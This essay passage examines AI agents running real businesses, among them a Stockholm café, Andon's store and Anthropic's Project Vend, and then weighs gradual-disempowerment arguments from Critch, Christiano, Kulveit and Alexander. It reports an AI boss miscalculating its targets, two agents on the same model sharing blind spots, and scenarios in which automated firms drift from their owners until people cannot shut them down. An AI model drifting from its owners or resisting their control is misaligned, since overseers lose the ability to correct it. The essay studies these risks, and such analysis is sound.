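The other business, a café in Stockholm, opened the same month and is run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, found suppliers and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that about a month after opening, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that spending was for setup, but sales haven't recovered since. In November, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported fewer than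 ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

Alexander assumed that replacing the battery company's chief executive with an AI would save money. At the Stockholm café, however, the AI alone can use up a day's revenue, before the cost of coffee and baristas. A busier café would spread the AI's cost over more customers, and the price of a given level of AI ability has tended to fall. The vending machines suggest that an AI manager can already cover its own cost in a very simple business with customers nearby.

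All of these businesses still have human owners and customers. Andon's founders signed the lease for Andon Market, and Andon Labs legally employs the staff, although the store's website calls it San Francisco's first "AI-owned boutique" and carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner". *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. One clerk said it was almost as though he ran the store himself and the AI had a checklist.

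The shops can also survive losses that would close an ordinary business. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* explains that Andon makes most of its money by testing new models for AI companies before release. A failing café can therefore still be useful to it as research. In September the company began offering its software to other people who want an AI to run their businesses. If it works, they will stop managing their businesses but still own them, as Davidson expected.

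### AIs that deal with other AIs

In an ascended economy, machines would mostly do business with one another, and the second phase of Project Vend gives a small example of how that can go wrong. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI boss named Seymour Cash to set targets and stop the giveaways. In one message, Cash praised a day's revenue of $408.75 and said the shop was $12,287.25 short of its $15,000 quarterly target, but by Cash's own figures the shortfall was $12,350.80.

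Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash, the shop's chief executive, approved roughly eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable despite Cash's management. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so they had many of the same blind spots.

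That weakens the hope that markets will correct each firm's mistakes. If copies of one model run both the steelmaker and the carmaker, both may miss a fault in the steel. After the first phase, Anthropic had also warned that errors could cascade among agents built on similar models. The problem isn't inevitable. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit. Anthropic credited this success to the clear division of labour between Clothius and Claudius.

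Researchers have also begun to test bargaining and competition directly. Andon's Vending-Bench has models run simulated vending machines, where they negotiate with suppliers and can compete with each other, and the company repeats the simulation hundreds of times. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes Anthropic's own trials, from the office fridge to a marketplace, all of which used real money and goods. Experiments like these can show whether agents haggle well or cheat, but not whether a closed loop of firms could sustain itself.

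### Signs in the wider economy

National statistics might show roughly whether the economy as a whole is moving away from serving people, which a few small shops can't show. The 2025 paper that Davidson was answering puts consumer spending at about 70% of the American economy and wages and other pay for work at about 60% of income. On these figures, most output still goes to households, and most income still comes from work.

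If the steel and robot firms became a large part of the economy, the consumer share would fall, because statisticians would count the new robots as investment. They wouldn't count the steel separately, because it is used up in making the robots. But a loop that made up 0.1% of the economy and sold nothing to people would lower the consumer share from 70% to 69.93%, too small a change to notice. A larger fall could also come from companies building data centres, which counts as investment even if they expect to sell the results to human customers later. The measure also doesn't show who is spending, since a billionaire's yacht counts as consumption just as groceries do.

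Labour's share of income is a better measure of how far machines have replaced workers. It would probably fall a long way if machines took over most jobs. But it could also fall because firms faced less competition and kept more profit, and it doesn't measure whether the profit goes to pensioners, a few rich families or a foundation with no living owner.

The Remote Labor Index measures the replacement of workers more directly. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

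That is an enormous change in thirteen months, and it makes the second step of Alexander's story, the loss of the workers, much easier to imagine for jobs done on a computer. The index leaves out physical work and doesn't test whether an agent can find clients, win their trust or keep a business solvent, all of which have gone badly in Stockholm. Even an agent that scored 100% would be doing projects somebody else had asked for, and whoever owned or rented the agent would get the fee.

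## Gradual disempowerment and whether people would survive

Owners who collect the fee for an AI's work still have money to bid for what they need to live. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) describe dangerous situations, including one in which most people have lost that ability and have "no power to bid for the continued preservation of the human species".

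Critch and Krueger's scenario starts harmlessly, with idealists setting up autonomous corporations to make finance or supply chains more efficient. Similar corporations later move into mining, oil and forestry. If a group of these corporations can meet all its needs internally, people have nothing to offer it in trade. Critch and Krueger credit Alan Turing with an early version of this argument in 1951. The threat to people comes mainly from side effects, because these corporations might use up resources or release waste without regard for what human bodies need. Critch and Krueger allow that the leading corporations might instead agree to provide people with welfare and a clean environment, even though people no longer produce anything the corporations want.

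### The production web

Critch (2021) turned this into a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies buy software to help their managers, then let it replace the managers. The most automated companies negotiate faster than the rest, so they increasingly deal with one another. These companies include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which can operate with no input from companies outside it.

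Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Meanwhile, goods become so cheap that nobody can show in court that customers have suffered. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run low until no people survive.

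Alexander could explain a closed loop only as an accident or a rich person's whim. In Pueyo's account, firms outgrow their rivals by paying people less. In Critch's story, each company picks the partner that answers fastest, and the loop forms as a by-product.

Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks and regulators keep up for a while, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries either copy them or fall behind. Every version ends the same way, and Critch concludes that fixing or closing one company wouldn't prevent this, because competition would push others into the same role. But he wrote all the versions himself, so the shared ending is weak evidence that the real world would behave this way. One reader pointed out that the stories assume companies always make the most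 efficient change, whereas large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can object.

### If every firm serves its shareholders

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, raised a more basic objection in the comments. He agreed that competition would push firms to automate, save and invest, but said a firm whose AIs did what its shareholders wanted could do all this and still give them the proceeds when they asked. He asked at what point such a firm would use its resources against its owners. If food or oxygen ran short, he expected AIs working for people to work as hard to secure supplies as to build factories.

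Critch answered that firms can serve their owners more or less faithfully. In his scenario, a board of directors at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to consult them less often. The AI warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all boards stop doing this, but they fail to agree, and antitrust law may discourage them from trying.

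Critch added that tiny departures from an original aim can accumulate. If each of a million steps preserves 99.99% of the aim, practically nothing is left at the end (0.9999^1,000,000 is about 4 × 10^-44). Like Alexander's example of a hundred layers of firms, this calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors.

Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner wants is a textbook case of a misaligned AI, so the two disagreed partly over what "misaligned" means. Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost a firm too little to put it at much of a competitive disadvantage. Critch thought that ignoring people would bring a real advantage early on, and that a faction interested only in growth could gain influence in one country until rival countries copied it.

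Christiano asked why that faction would get ahead, when people who care about human welfare can invest just as heavily. Critch suggested that groups with one simple goal would find it easier to cooperate. Christiano doubted this, because an American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese competitors would lose business to them. Critch explained well how owners could lose track of what their firms were doing, but his explanation of why the firms would stop paying them was much weaker.

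### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper Davidson was answering, extends the argument beyond firms. It describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and states as machines replace them there. This could happen without a sudden takeover, even if no AI sought power or disobeyed.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people largely because they depend on people, though people also influence them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Ideas need people to hold them, so a belief that ruins every community that adopts it tends to disappear. If AIs could work, fight and spread ideas, institutions and ideas would depend less on people.

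When it discusses states, the paper compares them to countries funded by oil, whose governments depend less on taxes and so can listen less to taxpayers. The effect isn't inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although most Norwegians still work and pay tax. Pensioners are another awkward case for the theory, because governments treat many of them fairly well even though they no longer work or serve in the army. But they vote, and their working children would object if the state let them starve.

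The paper also argues that a remedy in one institution can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on the government's payments and the government no longer needs their taxes. If citizens ask the state to protect them from very persuasive machines, the state gains more control over what they read and hear. Companies can also spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

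The same changes could also make governments less responsive to their citizens, so governments might not keep the economy under control. But the paper relies on history and analogy, and nobody has measured how much states treat citizens well because they need them and how much because of laws and habits. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to judge, because no society has yet run without human labour.

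### What the paper took from Alexander

In their main text, Kulveit and colleagues cite Alexander's 2016 essay for the ideas that some AI systems may in effect own themselves and that groups of automated corporations could form self-sufficient parts of the economy. They say these groups could lead to the society without conscious beings that Bostrom imagined. Their reference list does not include "Meditations on Moloch".

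The paper's central claim is nevertheless closer to the 2014 essay, in which a coffee plantation treats people well only while it needs them. Kulveit and colleagues also use coffee as an example, to show how many people's work goes into one cup. The resemblance doesn't prove that they took the idea from Alexander. They also cite economists who had considered whether AI could price people out of basic necessities, Millidge's essay on the aristocracy, and a later version of the production web.

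Critch's connection to Alexander is easier to document. In his 2021 post, he credits Alexander with the term "ascended economy" and also mentions "Meditations on Moloch", because the production web had reminded several of his colleagues of that essay. He lists both essays as earlier thinking on the subject but doesn't say they gave him the idea.

Alexander had described self-owning firms, closed loops and the loss of people's value as workers and customers. In 2014 he had also worried that politicians serve voters only as far as doing so wins elections, and that propaganda was improving faster than people's ability to see through it. So he had touched on all three of the paper's institutions. He didn't discuss a state's need for taxes and soldiers, or how using one institution to rescue people could leave them weaker in another. In 2016 he expected the worst once corporations became superintelligent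 and could outwit their rules, whereas the paper's argument holds even if AIs follow their instructions.

### Living at the margins

Alexander's two essays disagree about what would happen to people. In 2014 he considered Bostrom's suggestion that, even if something else took over almost the whole universe, it could set aside a small preserve for humanity. Alexander thought competition would never leave people "even one lousy galaxy". He compared this to rats overrunning an island, which don't reserve a corner for rats that make art, and to cancer cells, which don't spare the lungs because the body needs oxygen.

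In 2016, Alexander thought shareholders might live very well for a time. An economy that had spread across the galaxy would have far more capacity than a few billion people could use, and he imagined it bringing them glacier water from Pluto. Later the corporations might kill the shareholders to raise their share price, if other automated firms were ready to replace them as investors. In his most hopeful version, the corporations set up a rule of law among themselves to protect growth, and he wondered whether this would "involve not killing all humans".

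The difference comes from what each essay assumes about property. The rats all eat from one supply, and none can keep part of it for itself. Shareholders have a legal claim, which protects them as long as something enforces it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but their cultures have little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich.

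Suppose a household receives $50,000 a year from shares and spends $10,000 of it on food and energy. If the economy grows tenfold while the household's income and bills stay the same, it lives as well as before, although its share of total income has fallen to a tenth of what it was. But if data centres and robot factories bid up the price of land and electricity until food and energy cost four times as much, the same purchases would take $40,000 of its unchanged income, leaving $10,000 for rent, medicine and everything else. A poorer household that still received $25,000 a year, and used to spend $8,000 of it on food and energy, would now need $32,000 for them and would go hungry or cold.

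Entertainment might be almost free by then, so average inflation could look mild. High food and energy prices would normally attract new farms and power stations, and people who owned land would get richer. The danger is greatest for people who own no land, particularly if machines can earn more from a field than a farmer can.

### Critch's estimate

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (October 2024) gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave another 50% chance that they would survive this stage but gradually hand the Earth over to AI and die from pollution, lack of resources, war or some combination. Of that 50%, 40 percentage points were for a process that begins between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. His figures imply that if people got past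 the first danger, they would still have about a 77% chance of dying from the second (50/65).

This is far higher than his estimate in the comments in 2021, when he gave at least a 10% chance that competition would push rival cultures to give up control of their technology this century until people died out.

Part of Critch's reason is that he expects between 1% and 10% of humanity to tolerate an economy that excludes people. He thinks this minority would gain power as the economy grew, until AI replaced them too. Some would care only about getting rich before they died, and others think AI deserves to succeed humanity. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals, but those colleagues aren't a random sample.

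One reader of the LessWrong copy of the post replied that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. If so, the hard part would be agreeing that the danger was real and on what to do about it, and AI could help with both. The outcome to which Critch gives a 50% chance would require the willing minority to outmanoeuvre everyone else within about a decade, so that figure looks high.

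Critch's remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that powerful businesses have a stake in keeping people alive. He had co-founded a healthcare company. Another reader asked how these industries could keep their political influence once people had no economic or military power. Critch answered that people would have to keep some power, almost by definition, and gave humanity about a 15% chance of managing it.

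### Why people might last

The best argument that people would survive is that supporting them would cost relatively little. If eight billion people each needed $10,000 a year, the total would be $80 trillion, a large part of what the world produces now. In an economy a thousand times bigger, that would be less than 0.1% of output, and even owners who cared only slightly about other people could pay it.

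People wouldn't quickly lose their money to competition either. Christiano considered a person who saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that person's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the share falls by only about 31%, and the person is nearly 7,000 times richer. The mathematics endowment that came to own half of everything after 80 rounds would need about 825 rounds to get there if people consumed only 5% of their profits instead of half.

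But the $80 trillion figure holds only if food still costs roughly what it does now. The Earth's farmland can't grow a thousandfold along with the economy, and if land prices rise as fast as the economy does, people's upkeep won't shrink to a tiny share of it. Money also can't buy everything people need. A family can't buy its own breathable atmosphere while thousands of factories damage the air, so somebody would have to restrain the factories.

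Another commenter on the production web argued that a handful of major powers could force a slowdown. The commenter pointed out that governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less important than human survival, and have so far avoided nuclear war. If AI advisers honestly told leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die, they would have strong reasons to make a deal. Critch thought the decline could be too gradual to prompt such a deal. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to restrict what AIs can own and tax what they earn. They expect these rules to delay disempowerment at most, because countries that give up the profits of AI may fall behind those that don't.

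People might also survive because the machines care about them. Humans keep nature reserves for animals that can't pay, trade or vote, which is a counterexample to Alexander's claim that competition never leaves a preserve. But reserves last because a government keeps farmers and poachers out, and many species have died out elsewhere. Machines that valued people would need a way to stop other machines from taking the land.

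For people to die out in this way, automated firms would have to be able to run their entire supply chain, from mines to chip factories. Either looking after people would have to cost enough to matter in competition, or nobody would be able to restrain the firms doing the damage. And AIs working for people would have to fail to warn them in time, or people would have to ignore the warning.

Once nobody needs their labour, people will survive only if owners, laws or well-disposed machines still protect them. These protections could all fail together, because owners and laws both rely on the state. If AIs run most of the state, all three depend on whether those AIs still act on people's behalf.
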